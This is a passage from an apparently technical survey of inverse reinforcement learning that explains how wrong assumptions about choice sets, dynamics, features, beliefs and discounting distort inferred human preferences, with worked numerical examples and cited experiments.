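The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong choice set often made no difference to the quality of the observer's plan. Regret is measured against an observer who has the right choice set but still doesn't know the true reward. It can be negative because a wrong set can, by luck, bring an observer's inference closer to the true reward.

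Freedman and colleagues use a theorem to explain why classes A1 and A2 are mirror images. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either set, and each pair of sets is just as likely to occur with the person's and the observer's sets swapped. Swapping them reverses the sign of the regret, so the average regret is zero, though any one observer can still be badly wrong. The theorem doesn't cover the commuter who would switch to the train as soon as it was running, because their choice depends on which set they have.

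B3 was by far the worst class. Its highest regret was 24.7, compared with 1.6 for B2 and 1.2 for A3. That single run accounts for half of the B3 average, so the average is a poor guide to a typical case. Freedman and colleagues explain the danger with a clearer example. A person has only two paths available, both long and full of lava, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The observer doesn't know about the other bad path and assumes that the person could have taken several shorter paths with less lava. The demonstrated path is the worst in the observer's set, so the observer concludes that the person likes lava and long walks, when they dislike both.

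Freedman and colleagues argue that this complete reversal can't happen in B2 if the person had at least two options. In B2, the observer's choice set includes everything the person could have done, so it must include something worse than what they chose, and the observer gets at least that comparison right. They therefore suggest that observers err on the side of assuming a large choice set.

The commuter example shows why the condition about two options matters. If the commuter would rather take the train but can only take the bus, and the observer assumes both are available, the case belongs to B2. The commuter has rejected nothing, so the observer's only comparison is the false one between the bus and the train, and the observer wrongly concludes that the commuter prefers the bus. Assuming a large choice set is therefore bad advice when people may have had no choice.

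The commuter is also an exception to another result. In the simulations, observers who assumed too large a set of options tended to be underconfident, and those who assumed too small a set tended to be overconfident. The commuter's observer assumed too large a set, because it included a train that wasn't running, yet was far too confident. The direction of the error evidently depends on which options the observer adds.

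Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that randomly generated choice sets are unrealistic, and they tested a plausible human bias in a fifth grid. The simulated person took the word "goal" to mean the end of the journey and considered only paths that finished there. One path avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so the person didn't consider it and demonstrated a long path through lava instead. The observer assumed that the person had considered the safe path and rejected it. That one extra path in the observer's choice set produced a regret of 0.666, nearly three times the B2 average.

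### Consequences the observer gets wrong

The observer can know exactly which actions were available and still be wrong about their outcomes. Suppose a driver takes an icy road that the observer thinks is dry. Driving fast saves time worth 1 to the driver, and a crash is worth −60. At high speed, the chance of a crash is 5% on ice and 0.1% on a dry road, while driving slowly is always safe. On the ice, driving fast is worth 1 − 0.05 × 60 = −2 compared with driving slowly, and with β = 1 the driver goes slowly 88% of the time.

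The observer has to explain this caution on what they believe is a dry road. If they know how much the driver dislikes crashing, they will conclude that the driver values saving time at −1.94, and so prefers to arrive late. If they instead know how much the driver values time, they will conclude that the driver's aversion to a crash is 3,000, fifty times the true figure. Both explanations fit the behaviour exactly, so which false preference the observer attributes to the driver depends on their other assumptions.

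Both estimates also fail on a road that really is dry. The driver would go fast there 72% of the time, but either false reward predicts 12%, so a car programmed with one of them would usually go slowly on dry roads. The observer would make the same mistake if the road were dry and the driver wrongly thought it was icy, since the driver would behave the same way.

Sometimes the wrong dynamics are built into the algorithm, as in the maximum entropy formula that treats luck as something a person can choose. Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with a choice between a long, safe route to a goal and a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state with a reward of −100. The goal is worth 1, so the safe route is always better on average. But the formula treats reaching the goal by the shortcut as something the person can choose for a small fixed penalty, log 2 ≈ 0.69, so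 it predicts that someone who discounts later rewards heavily enough will take the shortcut. If that person takes the safe route instead, an observer using the formula will see more visits to the state along that route than the formula predicts. By the rule for feature counts, the observer will raise the weight on that state and conclude that the person likes being there, when the person only wants to avoid a gamble.

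### Features the observer leaves out

An observer with the correct choice set and dynamics can still infer a false preference if their list of features omits what the person cares about. Suppose someone with a bad knee can walk home along a flat, scenic river path or over a steep, dull hill. They care only about avoiding the climb, which is worth 1.5 to them, and with β = 1 they take the river path 82% of the time. If the observer's list includes scenery but not steepness, a weight of 1.5 on scenery fits these choices perfectly, so the observer infers a preference for scenery that the person does not have. Given a later choice between a flat, dull path and a steep, scenic one, the person will take the flat path 82% of the time, but the observer will predict 18%.

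The same error can occur in large applications. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used IRL on 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model had 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. If such a project left out hills, its model could attribute people's avoidance of hills to other differences between hilly and flat routes. Adding more trips would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it.

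Dynamic discrete choice models allow for factors that only the person knows about, but the standard formulas treat them as noise unrelated to the features the observer records. A sore knee that flares up on random days roughly fits this assumption, but a permanent dislike of hills doesn't, because the flat route is always the scenic one.

Long-term goals are easy to leave out of a model because the data may not include them. An observer who sees the 99 boring days in Steinhardt and Evans's example, but not the goal on day 100, will predict that the person keeps doing the task even when a shortcut to the goal becomes available. Steinhardt and Evans think real data will often have this gap. An internet company might know that a student read course notes and Wikipedia most days, but have no record of the exam they passed or the internship they got as a result. The company could collect data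 on millions of such students without filling the gap, because exams and internships mostly happen offline.

### Deciding what counts as an action

So far the observer has had a list of the person's actions, but with video they have to make that list themselves. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this difficulty with a film of two pilots. An action may be as small as a nudge of the controls or a nod to the other pilot, and the film may jump forward in time between shots.

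If the observer labels the pilot's reflexive blow against his attacker as an action, it becomes part of his policy, and the model compares it with things he could have done instead. He hit back more often than an indifferent person would have, so the model infers that he places more weight on hitting people. If the observer instead treats the reflex as part of the transition function, as something that happens to the pilot's arm when someone attacks him, the same footage is no evidence about his values. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm can't learn which treatment is right, because it never observes the mental processes that connect rewards to actions.

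Computer logs avoid much of this problem because a website can store the page a person saw and every click and scroll they made. But Steinhardt and Evans note that many people have limited ability to use a computer, and that some preferences, such as those about physical activities, are hard to learn from clicks.

Robotics researchers have tried to extract actions from video automatically using latent action models, which have two parts. The first compares two successive frames and summarises the change in a short code, and the second uses the earlier frame and the code to predict the later one. Training both parts to predict well should make the code record what the agent did. This works if the agent causes most of the changes in the picture. In ordinary video, though, people walk past in the background and the camera shakes, and recording these changes in the code also improves the prediction.

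*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) analyses this by dividing the state into a part that the agent controls and a part that changes by itself, such as the background. *Segment to Focus* (2026) uses the same division and calls the two parts control-endogenous and control-exogenous. For a linear version of the model, Lee and colleagues prove that if the background varies enough, every solution with the lowest prediction error has background information in the code. This is because the part of the model that predicts the later frame doesn't receive that frame as input, so it can get information about the new background only from the code.

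They also tested a trained, nonlinear model on videos of robot arms, each paired with a copy in which a different robot made the same movements. They gave the first part of the model an earlier frame showing the original robot and a later frame showing the other one. The second part then drew something that looked like the other robot. It would have drawn the original robot in its new position if the code from the first part had recorded only the movement, so the inferred "action" had included the change of robot. On a standard measure of image quality, the result was 7.3 decibels worse than the model's normal prediction of the original robot, but only 1.9 decibels worse than its normal prediction of the other one.

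In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025), Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues measured how much this affects performance. They recorded simulated bodies walking, running and hopping in front of moving backgrounds, with a shaking camera and changing colours. An existing method recovered the true actions poorly. Nikulin and colleagues argue that limiting how much information the code can hold, which is meant to make it keep only the actions, can instead make it drop them, because the background may explain the changes more easily. Changing the design made the codes eight times better by their measure, but systems trained on them did only slightly better than ones that imitated the few examples with known actions. Using the true actions for 2.5% of the data while learning the codes improved performance by a factor of 4.2 on average, to a little under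 half that of a system trained on true actions throughout.

*Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) tries to separate the agent from its surroundings by first dividing each video into objects. According to the paper, a model can learn patterns that aren't causal when the background happens to change along with the agent's actions.

These experiments were about training robots, and none inferred a reward function. But if an observer used such codes as the actions in IRL, passing traffic could look like something the person had chosen. Someone who walked to work along a busy road would then see more traffic than the model expected, and the observer would conclude that they liked traffic.

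Even a perfect system for recognising actions would identify only what the person did. If it correctly recognises that the pilot deliberately hit his attacker, the observer still has to decide whether the pilot had room to step back or time to call for help. A camera doesn't record the actions a person could have taken, but the observer needs to know them to calculate how often an indifferent person would have done the same thing.

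## What can the state of the world reveal about what people want?

Sometimes an observer has no record of a person's actions and sees only the place where the person has been living. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) gives the example of walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. Most visitors would take care not to knock it down, even if they had never seen one before. A house of cards doesn't form by itself, so somebody must have put a lot of effort into building it, and they probably wouldn't have done so unless they cared about the result.

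Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, proposed that robots could infer what people want from the state of the world, because a place where people have been acting is already partly arranged to suit them. In their main example, someone tells a new household robot to go to a door but forgets to add that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. The vase is still intact, although its owner has been walking around it for some time. An owner who didn't care about it would probably have knocked it over by now.

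An intact vase is stronger evidence that its owner values it if an indifferent owner would probably have broken it. Suppose an indifferent owner would break it with probability 0.05 a day, and an owner who values it never would. With an indifferent owner, the vase survives 60 days with probability 0.95^60 ≈ 0.046, so finding it intact favours "they value it" by about 22 to 1. If the vase was in a locked cabinet where nobody could break it, it would have survived either way, so its survival is not evidence that the owner values it.

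An observer who isn't sure whether the cabinet was locked should be much more cautious. If there is a 10% chance that it was, an indifferent owner's vase survives with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.046 ≈ 0.14, and the evidence falls to about 7 to 1. It can never exceed 10 to 1, however long the vase lasts. The observer's confidence also depends on how many of their things people care about. If they care about only one in twenty, evidence of 22 to 1 leaves the observer 53% confident that the owner values the vase.

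### Adding up the possible pasts

*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) first describes an ideal method that would take far too long. The observer goes through every possible reward function, simulates what a person with those preferences would have done, and keeps the ones that could have led to the present state. The practical version, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), assumes that the observer knows the transition function, the relevant features, and the number of steps T the person has been acting. It also assumes that the person follows the maximum causal entropy model.

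The algorithm starts with a guess at the feature weights θ and works out the policy that a person with those weights would follow. This gives a probability for every possible history. The probability of the observed state s₀ is the sum over all the histories of length T that end in it:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(history | θ).

The algorithm then changes the weights to make this probability larger, by following the gradient

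∇ log P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(history | s₀, θ) ∇ log P(history | θ).

The last factor is the gradient that ordinary IRL would use if the observer had watched that history. This gradient compares observed features with expected ones. The observer didn't watch any history, so the algorithm averages the gradient over all possible histories, weighting each by its probability given the present state. It computes this average by moving forward one time step at a time and keeping running totals for each state, so it doesn't have to list every history. It then updates the reward weights and starts again.

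Suppose the person crossed the room once, walking over the vase, over a carpet or over bare floor. With all the weights at zero, each route has probability 1/3. Because the vase is intact, the person didn't take the first route, so the other two have probability 1/2 each. The gradient is therefore 0 − 1/3 = −1/3 for a broken vase and 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 for walking on carpet. With β = 1 and a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on each weight, the weights settle at −0.26 for a broken vase and 0.14 for the carpet. The positive carpet weight implies a slight liking for carpets, which arises because a person who likes carpets would have been less likely to walk into the vase.

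### Tests in small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five grid worlds where the robot's instructions left out something the person cared about. The RLSP robot maximised a weighted sum of the reward specified in its instructions and the inferred reward. They compared it with three other robots. One followed only its instructions, another was penalised for any change to the features of the starting state, and the third was penalised for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

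| World | Instructions only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Moving toy train | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Apple picking, no instructions | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Batteries, full instructions | Succeeded | Partly | Partly | Succeeded |
| Batteries, incomplete instructions | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
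| Vase far from the person's route | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

The train ran around a track and broke if a robot stepped on it. A robot penalised for change broke the train immediately, because that kept it in one place. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, because the train would have moved no matter what the person wanted.

In the apple world, the basket had started empty and now held two apples. RLSP inferred that the person wanted apples in the basket, and the robot kept picking them. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, because a robot could end up doing a task it had inferred instead of the one it was given.

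In the battery test, the person had used one of two batteries to keep the train running. RLSP inferred both that they wanted the train to run and that they didn't want batteries, because either preference would explain why a battery had gone into the train. The robot behaved correctly in the test, but the second inference might lead it to throw away spare batteries in a house with a bin.

RLSP failed with the distant vase because the person would never have gone near it. If an indifferent owner would break a vase with probability 0.005 a day instead of 0.05, its survival for 60 days favours "they value it" by only 1.35 to 1. The penalties worked here because they protect things whether or not anybody cares about them, which is also why they hindered using the batteries.

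Shah and colleagues built these worlds to demonstrate the method's properties. They gave the observer the correct transition function and a hand-written list of features, and they tuned the balance between the instructions and the inferred reward for each method.

That balance is hard to set. The inferred reward usually favours leaving things as they are, because it comes from assuming the person wanted the current state. But people give a robot instructions when they want something to change. If a room is messy, the inferred reward won't encourage the robot to tidy it, even when the owner has just asked it to. Shah and Krasheninnikov think the robot should ideally notice such conflicts and ask about them.

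### How long, and from where?

In the first tests, the robot knew exactly where the person had started. Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with every starting state equally likely, which weakened some of the correct inferences. For example, the weight on apples fell because the basket might already have had apples in it. But the inferred liking for carpets almost disappeared, and the robot now avoided the distant vase. Some of the newly possible starting points were on the far side of the vase, and a person setting off from there could have broken it.

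Mistakes about T did more damage. If the observer assumes that the person has taken only a step or two, almost any goal could explain the result. If the assumed time is too long, the observer still learns what to avoid, since an unbroken vase looks more valuable the longer it has supposedly survived. But someone who has apparently picked only two apples in 100 steps will seem not to care much about apples, even if they really picked them in the last few steps. In the battery world, the only history that fits 100 steps is one in which the person waited until the 98th to replace the battery, which makes little sense under any reward function.

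Shah and colleagues describe the decline as graceful, because at worst the robot did about as well as it did with its instructions alone. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) call the method highly sensitive to T. Both descriptions fit the results. The robot had reasonable instructions to fall back on, but an observer trying only to learn the person's preferences would have no such fallback.

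### Simulating the past in larger worlds

Even running totals are impractical when there are too many states to list. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sum over histories with a sample of plausible ones. Its method, Deep RLSP, trains one neural network to predict which action led to a given state and another to predict the state before it. It alternates between the two to work backwards to an earlier state, then simulates forwards from there using the policy for its current estimate of the reward. It then updates that estimate, giving more weight to features that are more common in the backward simulations than in the forward ones.

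Another network learns the features by turning each state into a list of 30 numbers from which it can reconstruct the state. The single observed state doesn't contain enough information to choose the features as well. Lindner and colleagues warn that with complete freedom, the algorithm might give a reward of 1 to the exact state it saw and 0 to all others.

The experiments used simulated bodies, including a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. A policy was first trained on the true reward, and the method then tried to recover the task from a single state in that policy's behaviour. The experiments also tested a much simpler method, which ignores the past and rewards states for resembling the observed one. The table gives the average true reward over three runs.

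| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Resemblance to the observed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| Hopping, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 |

The simple method did better on three of the four tasks. A state in these simulations includes speeds as well as positions, so a snapshot of a running cheetah shows that it is running, and there is little need to work out how it got there. The pendulum score is also less reliable than it looks, because a standard error of 299 over three runs means that one run did well and the other two failed.

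The past mattered more in other tests. From one state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance recognisably, though unsteadily, while the simple method produced nothing like it. Lindner and colleagues judged this by watching videos, because balancing had no true reward to measure. In the battery world, the simple method inferred that the robot should save the remaining battery, because the state it was imitating contained one. Recognising that the person had used the other battery requires considering the history.

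Deep RLSP still relied on an accurate simulator for its forward steps. When Lindner and colleagues used a learned model instead, the policies didn't work in the actual environment. Errors in the backward steps also accumulated, so simulating 30 steps into the past gave worse results than simulating 10. To explain the state of a house, a robot would have to simulate months into the past.

Chandra and colleagues allowed for pasts of any length instead of a fixed time span. They also dropped the assumption that the observed state is the end of the person's activity, which matters when someone is partway through a task. A ladder in the living room suggests that its owner is painting the ceiling, but an observer who assumes that the owner has finished will conclude that they want a ladder there. The new method is based on a technique from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards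 from the camera instead of following every ray from every lamp. It needed 10 simulated paths for each possible goal, whereas an earlier method had needed more than 300,000 in a small grid.

The model's conclusions correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people who looked at the same scenes. This supports it as a model of how people interpret a snapshot. The correlation is weaker evidence that the model can infer people's real goals, because the scenes were artificial, the list of possible goals was short, and people can misread each other.

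### Evidence from real shelves

Robotics researchers have tried to learn from arrangements that real people made. *ConSOR* (2023), for example, predicts where the remaining items should go in a partly filled pantry, on the assumption that the items already there match the owner's intended scheme. To test several such systems, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, asked 72 people to arrange household objects in pictures of fridges, cupboards and shelves, six times each.

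The best system, which was given both a person's earlier arrangements and the current one, put 59% of the objects where the person had. *ConSOR*, which was given only the current arrangement, did so for 37%. Part of that gap probably comes from the best system's use of a large language model, which has a lot of general knowledge about where things go. People also varied their own arrangements, so a jar's position on one occasion didn't necessarily mean that they wanted it only there. Ramachandruni and Chernova found that a stray object, such as a coffee mug in the fridge, could mislead their system.

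An object might be where it is for other reasons, which *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) divides into practicality, habit, keeping related things together, and common sense about what belongs where. Someone may keep a pan on the bottom shelf because they can't lift it any higher, and a taller robot that put it there would be copying their limitation.

Inferring preferences from the state of the world also depends on a choice set. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat the present state as a choice from all possible states, and value each state by averaging over the histories that could have led to it. They warn that the observer never sees such an implicit choice set and may assume the wrong one.

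### Things that nobody arranged

A natural feature, such as a hill that blocks the view from a house, is like the locked thermostat because the homeowner can't change it. An observer who knows this will infer nothing about whether the homeowner likes the hill. This avoids inferring a false preference but can miss a real one. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but didn't put there, so RLSP would never infer that they want it. The researchers consider this a minor problem for household robots and a potentially important one for more capable systems.

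Some changes happen by themselves. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that a vase gathers dust under almost any reward function, so the dust is little evidence of what the vase's owner wants. But an observer who doesn't know this, and thinks that vases stay clean until somebody makes them dirty, would see a dusty vase as the result of deliberate effort.

An inherited arrangement is evidence about whoever made it, and only gradually becomes evidence about the person who lives with it now. Suppose that a family moves into a house with green wallpaper. Redecorating is expensive, so even if they dislike the wallpaper, they replace it with probability only 0.001 a day, and if they like it they never do. After 60 days, the green wallpaper favours "they like it" by 1.06 to 1. After ten years the figure is 39 to 1, as long as they could afford to redecorate throughout. If they never could, it stays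 at 1 to 1. (They may also have grown to like it, which is a separate difficulty.)

Neglect can make people seem indifferent to things they care about. Lindner and colleagues mention a man whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. Suppose someone who wants a tidy room would tidy it on 30% of free evenings, and someone who doesn't mind the mess would do so on 5%. If the room stays messy for 14 evenings and the observer assumes they were all free, the mess favours indifference by 72 to 1. If the person was working on 12 of those evenings, the correct figure is 1.8 to 1.

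### Outcomes that nobody wanted

Most places are shaped by many people, but RLSP assumes that only one person was involved. Shah and colleagues suggest that an observer could look for preferences that people share even when their goals differ. People in the same house, for example, have different tasks but mostly agree about what to leave alone.

People may also act alike because they are following a norm. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) considers someone who carries their tray to the far end of a room to return it. They may want to, or there may be a norm that people return their trays. Because a norm applies to everyone, an observer can learn about it by watching several people, whereas knowing what one person wants is little help in working out what another wants. An observer whose model leaves out norms will wrongly conclude from a canteen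 full of returned trays that people enjoy carrying them.

People can also produce a result that all of them dislike. Suppose 1,000 people live in a town, and driving to work is worth 1 to each of them. The smoke from each car harms every resident by 0.01. A resident who drives gains 1 and loses 0.01 from their own smoke, so driving is always better for them. But if everyone drives, each resident loses 10 from the smoke and ends up 9 worse off than if nobody drove.

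An observer who treats the town as a single person will see smoke that the "person" could have prevented by giving up driving. If the observer knows that driving is worth 1, they will conclude that all this smoke bothers the residents by less than 1, when the true figure is 10. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores the constraints people impose on each other.

Watching each resident separately removes the false conclusion but barely reveals the true preference. With β = 1, a resident who minds the smoke drives on 72.9% of days, and one who doesn't mind it at all drives on 73.1%. An observer would need about 140 years of daily records from one resident before that difference was as large as the random error in the estimate. If the resident who minds the smoke could choose for the whole town between everyone driving and nobody driving, they would ban cars with a probability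 of 99.99%, which would reveal the preference at once.

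## How do false beliefs and systematic biases distort the inference?

People act on what they think will happen, so an observer who understands the environment perfectly can still misread someone with false beliefs about it. Suppose the café has closed for good, but the person who values a coffee at 5 hasn't heard. They still think there is an 80% chance it is open, so they set off for it as often as before. An observer who knows what the park's paths are worth, but assumes the person knows about the closure, will conclude that the person values the walk to the café itself at 3.6.

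One trip will correct this person's belief, but other false beliefs last much longer. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. The person may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. Each explanation implies a different preference, but the observer sees the same behaviour in all three cases.

### Rational expectations

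Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs about probabilities match the real ones. The observer can then count how often the café is open and use that frequency as the probability the person believes. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption, because it supplies the transition probabilities that behaviour alone would leave unknown.

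Without it, the observer can't separate beliefs from values. Let q be the probability the person assigns to the café being open, and c the value of a coffee to them. A trip is worth 0.9 × q × c, so their choices reveal only the product qc, which is 4 in the example. Someone who is sure the café is open and values coffee at 4 behaves like someone who thinks the chance is 80% and values it at 5, or someone who thinks it is 50% and values it at 8. Their behaviour differs only when their beliefs change. If the café starts announcing its opening hours and all three become sure it is open, they will go there 71%, 86% and 99% of the time, respectively.

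Researchers can separate people's rewards from their beliefs by assuming they have rational expectations, which specifies the beliefs. Alternatively, they can study people in a situation where the reward is already known and infer the beliefs.

### What tennis players believe about their serves

Rawat and Rust cite professional tennis as a case where it is reasonable to treat the reward as known. The server wants to win the game, so winning is worth 1 and losing 0. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, used a public database that records whether each serve went to the receiver's left, right or body to estimate how often each kind of serve landed in and how often the server then won the rally. Separately, they worked out what the servers would have to believe about these odds for their choices to make sense.

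Top tennis players vary the direction of their serves to stay unpredictable. If they do this as well as possible, every direction gives the same chance of winning, because otherwise they would gain by using the best one more often. The records showed unequal chances for most of the leading pairs of players. According to the estimates, the best choice of directions would have raised Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to about 92%. That figure assumes Djokovic kept receiving in the same way. He would eventually notice the change and adapt, so Anderson and colleagues don't recommend the strategy.

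They attribute most of the lost games to false beliefs about the two players' strengths and weaknesses, and little to poor planning. But the beliefs they inferred depended on how far ahead they assumed the players planned. If Andy Murray was trying to win the whole service game, his choices against Djokovic made sense only if his beliefs implied a 58% chance of winning it. He actually won 72%. If he was thinking only about the current point, the inferred beliefs also implied 72%. Among ten pairs of players, a standard measure of fit favoured planning one point ahead in four cases, one serve ahead in three and the whole game in one. In the other two, it favoured a purely statistical description over all three models. An observer who knows the reward therefore still has to choose a behavioural model.

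These tennis players have years of practice and a lot of money at stake, so rational expectations should be more plausible for them than for most people. They might still be wrong, partly because the errors on single serves are small. A player who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62% of service games instead of 50%, so a mistake that is hard to notice on any one point can substantially lower the chance of winning a game. People choosing a pension or a medical treatment get far less feedback than tennis players.

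### Learning what people think their actions do

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first infer a person's internal dynamics, meaning what the person thinks each action does, by watching them attempt tasks with known goals. When the person later pursues an unknown goal, they infer the reward using these beliefs in place of the real transition function.

The method assumes that the person follows the maximum causal entropy model, with soft Q-values calculated from their own beliefs. It searches for the beliefs that make the recorded actions most probable. A single task is not enough to identify these beliefs. If the person is always trying to reach the same square, a belief that every action leads straight there would explain anything they do. Using several goals rules this out, because the same beliefs have to explain movements in many directions. Reddy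 and colleagues also tried limiting the search to beliefs in which each action has the real effect of some available action, as when somebody confuses two buttons.

The method, which infers a person's beliefs before learning the reward, was tested on a simulated person moving around a 7 × 7 grid with scrambled controls, who might press "left" and go down. Ordinary IRL assumed the person knew what the buttons did and failed to learn the reward. With the inferred beliefs, the same algorithm learned it accurately. Another method, which estimated the reward and the beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. In a second simulation, the person ignored inertia, as people tend to do when they predict how objects move, and the method recovered this false belief.

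Twelve people then played a game in which they fired thrusters to try to land a spacecraft between two flags. The method compared 100 versions of the game's physics and found that the players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. Reddy and colleagues used this result to build an assistant. When a player pressed a button, the assistant worked out where the player expected the craft to go and fired whichever thruster would take it there. With the assistant, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often, both highly significant differences. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

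The assistant clearly helped, but its success is only indirect evidence about what the players believed. A player who knew how fast the craft moved but couldn't react in time might have pressed the same buttons. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help a player with slow reactions whatever they believed. The researchers had set the goal of the game, so the experiment with real people didn't test whether the method could discover an unknown goal. The method also requires a player's beliefs to stay the same throughout, which excludes anyone still learning the controls.

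### Nine days of procrastination

A person can know all the facts and still plan in ways the usual behavioural models don't allow. The best-studied example is time inconsistency, in which people make plans and later abandon them even though nothing unexpected has happened.

An ordinary discount factor reduces a reward by the same proportion for each extra day of delay, so the passing of time never changes which of two future rewards a person prefers. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person would rather have $100 now. If both rewards are 30 days further off, the $110 is worth $3.44 today and the $100 is worth $3.23, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. After 30 days, they change their mind and take the $100.

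Steinhardt and Evans give an example of how this can distort an inference. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work has a utility of −1 for her, and finishing has a utility of R, or very slightly less if she finishes later. She relaxes for eight days and does the work on the ninth.

A perfectly rational person would either start on the first day or never start. Suppose instead that Alice is Boltzmann-rational and that finishing is worth 2.5 to her. She loses almost nothing by waiting one more day, so she would be about equally likely to work or wait each day, and would wait six days in a row with a probability of about 1 in 64. If finishing were worth nothing to her, then with β = 3 she would wait on 95% of days, and six days in a row with probability 75%. After six days of waiting, the evidence favours the conclusion that she doesn't care about the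 paper by 48 to 1. When she then writes it, the odds fall to 8 to 1, but they still favour that wrong conclusion.

The observer in Steinhardt and Evans's version didn't know how noisy Alice's choices were, and inferred this along with R, the value she placed on finishing the task. After six days, the model that assumed optimal planning with random errors gave a very high probability that finishing was worth less to her than the effort it required. After nine days, she had completed the task and the estimate of R was almost back to its starting point, because the model now attributed all her choices to noise. A second model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never gave a high probability that she didn't care about finishing.

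To see how discounting explains the delay, suppose that k = 1, R = 2.5 and the reward arrives the day after Alice does the work. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she decides to do it tomorrow. The next day she makes the same calculation and puts it off again. On the ninth day she can't put it off any longer, so she does the work, because 0.25 is more than the 0 she would get from not doing it.

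Adding the bias to the model isn't enough to reveal what the paper is worth to Alice. Let R be that value and k her degree of impatience. If her choices contain no noise and R is between 1 + k and 1 + 2k, she will wait until the last day and then work. That range is 2 to 3 when k = 1, but 5 to 9 when k = 4, so an observer who doesn't know how impatient she is can't tell a mild wish to finish from a strong one. Economists have a similar difficulty with the ordinary discount factor, and according to Rawat and Rust they often assume a value for it.

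### A wrong explanation that predicts well

The theory that Alice doesn't care about her paper correctly predicts what she does on eight days out of nine. Such theories are right even more often when plans are longer, as in Steinhardt and Evans's example of 99 dull days spent working towards a goal on day 100.

Researchers often score a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, which penalises confident mistakes. This score may still favour a theory that gets the person's goal wrong. Suppose a person does dull work on 99 days out of 100, and the theory that they enjoy it gives dull work a probability of 99% every day. Its total score is 99 log 0.99 + log 0.01 = −5.6. A theory that identifies the goal, but is vague about how the person will get there, may give each day's actual behaviour a probability of 94%. Its total score is 100 log 0.94 = −6.2, which is worse.

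Somebody working towards a goal may do the work differently from somebody who enjoys it. A student with an exam coming up reads the chapters that will be on it, and an observer who knew about the exam could predict which ones. Steinhardt and Evans accept this argument as reasonable but warn that understanding the mechanism doesn't always improve prediction. Linguists expected language models to do better if they represented the tree structure of sentences, but for a long time models that treated text as a simple chain of words predicted the next word more accurately. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrating on those. In the example, that would mean giving special weight to day 100, although an observer would already have to know something about the goal to recognise which day mattered.

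### Temptation and ignorance together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that allows for both false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. It distinguishes naive discounters, who expect to keep to their present plans, from sophisticated ones, who correctly predict that they will give in to temptation.

Their example is a person looking for somewhere to eat. With k counted per step and set to 1, suppose a donut is worth 4 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 9. One donut shop is three steps away. The café is six steps away, on a route that passes a second branch of the donut shop after four steps. At the start, the café has a discounted value of 9/7 = 1.29 and the nearer donut shop 4/4 = 1, so a naive person sets off for the café. At the door of the second branch, a donut is worth 4 and the café, still two steps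 away, is worth 9/3 = 3, so they go in and eat a donut. A sophisticated person foresees this. If a detour reaches the café in seven steps without passing any donuts, they take it, because the café is then worth 9/8 = 1.13 at the start, still more than the nearer donut shop.

An observer who assumes optimal planning cannot easily explain the naive person's route, because someone who wanted donuts would have gone to the nearer shop and someone who wanted the café would have gone past the second donut shop. Evans and colleagues' model calculates how probable the route would be under each combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise. Under this model, either the choices were very noisy or the person is naive. If the person is naive, they must value the café more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist the donuts.

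Beliefs could also explain these choices. Perhaps the person didn't know about the nearer donut shop. The person who took the detour may have been heading for a noodle shop on the way, found it closed and settled for the café. The model assigns a probability to each of these possibilities.

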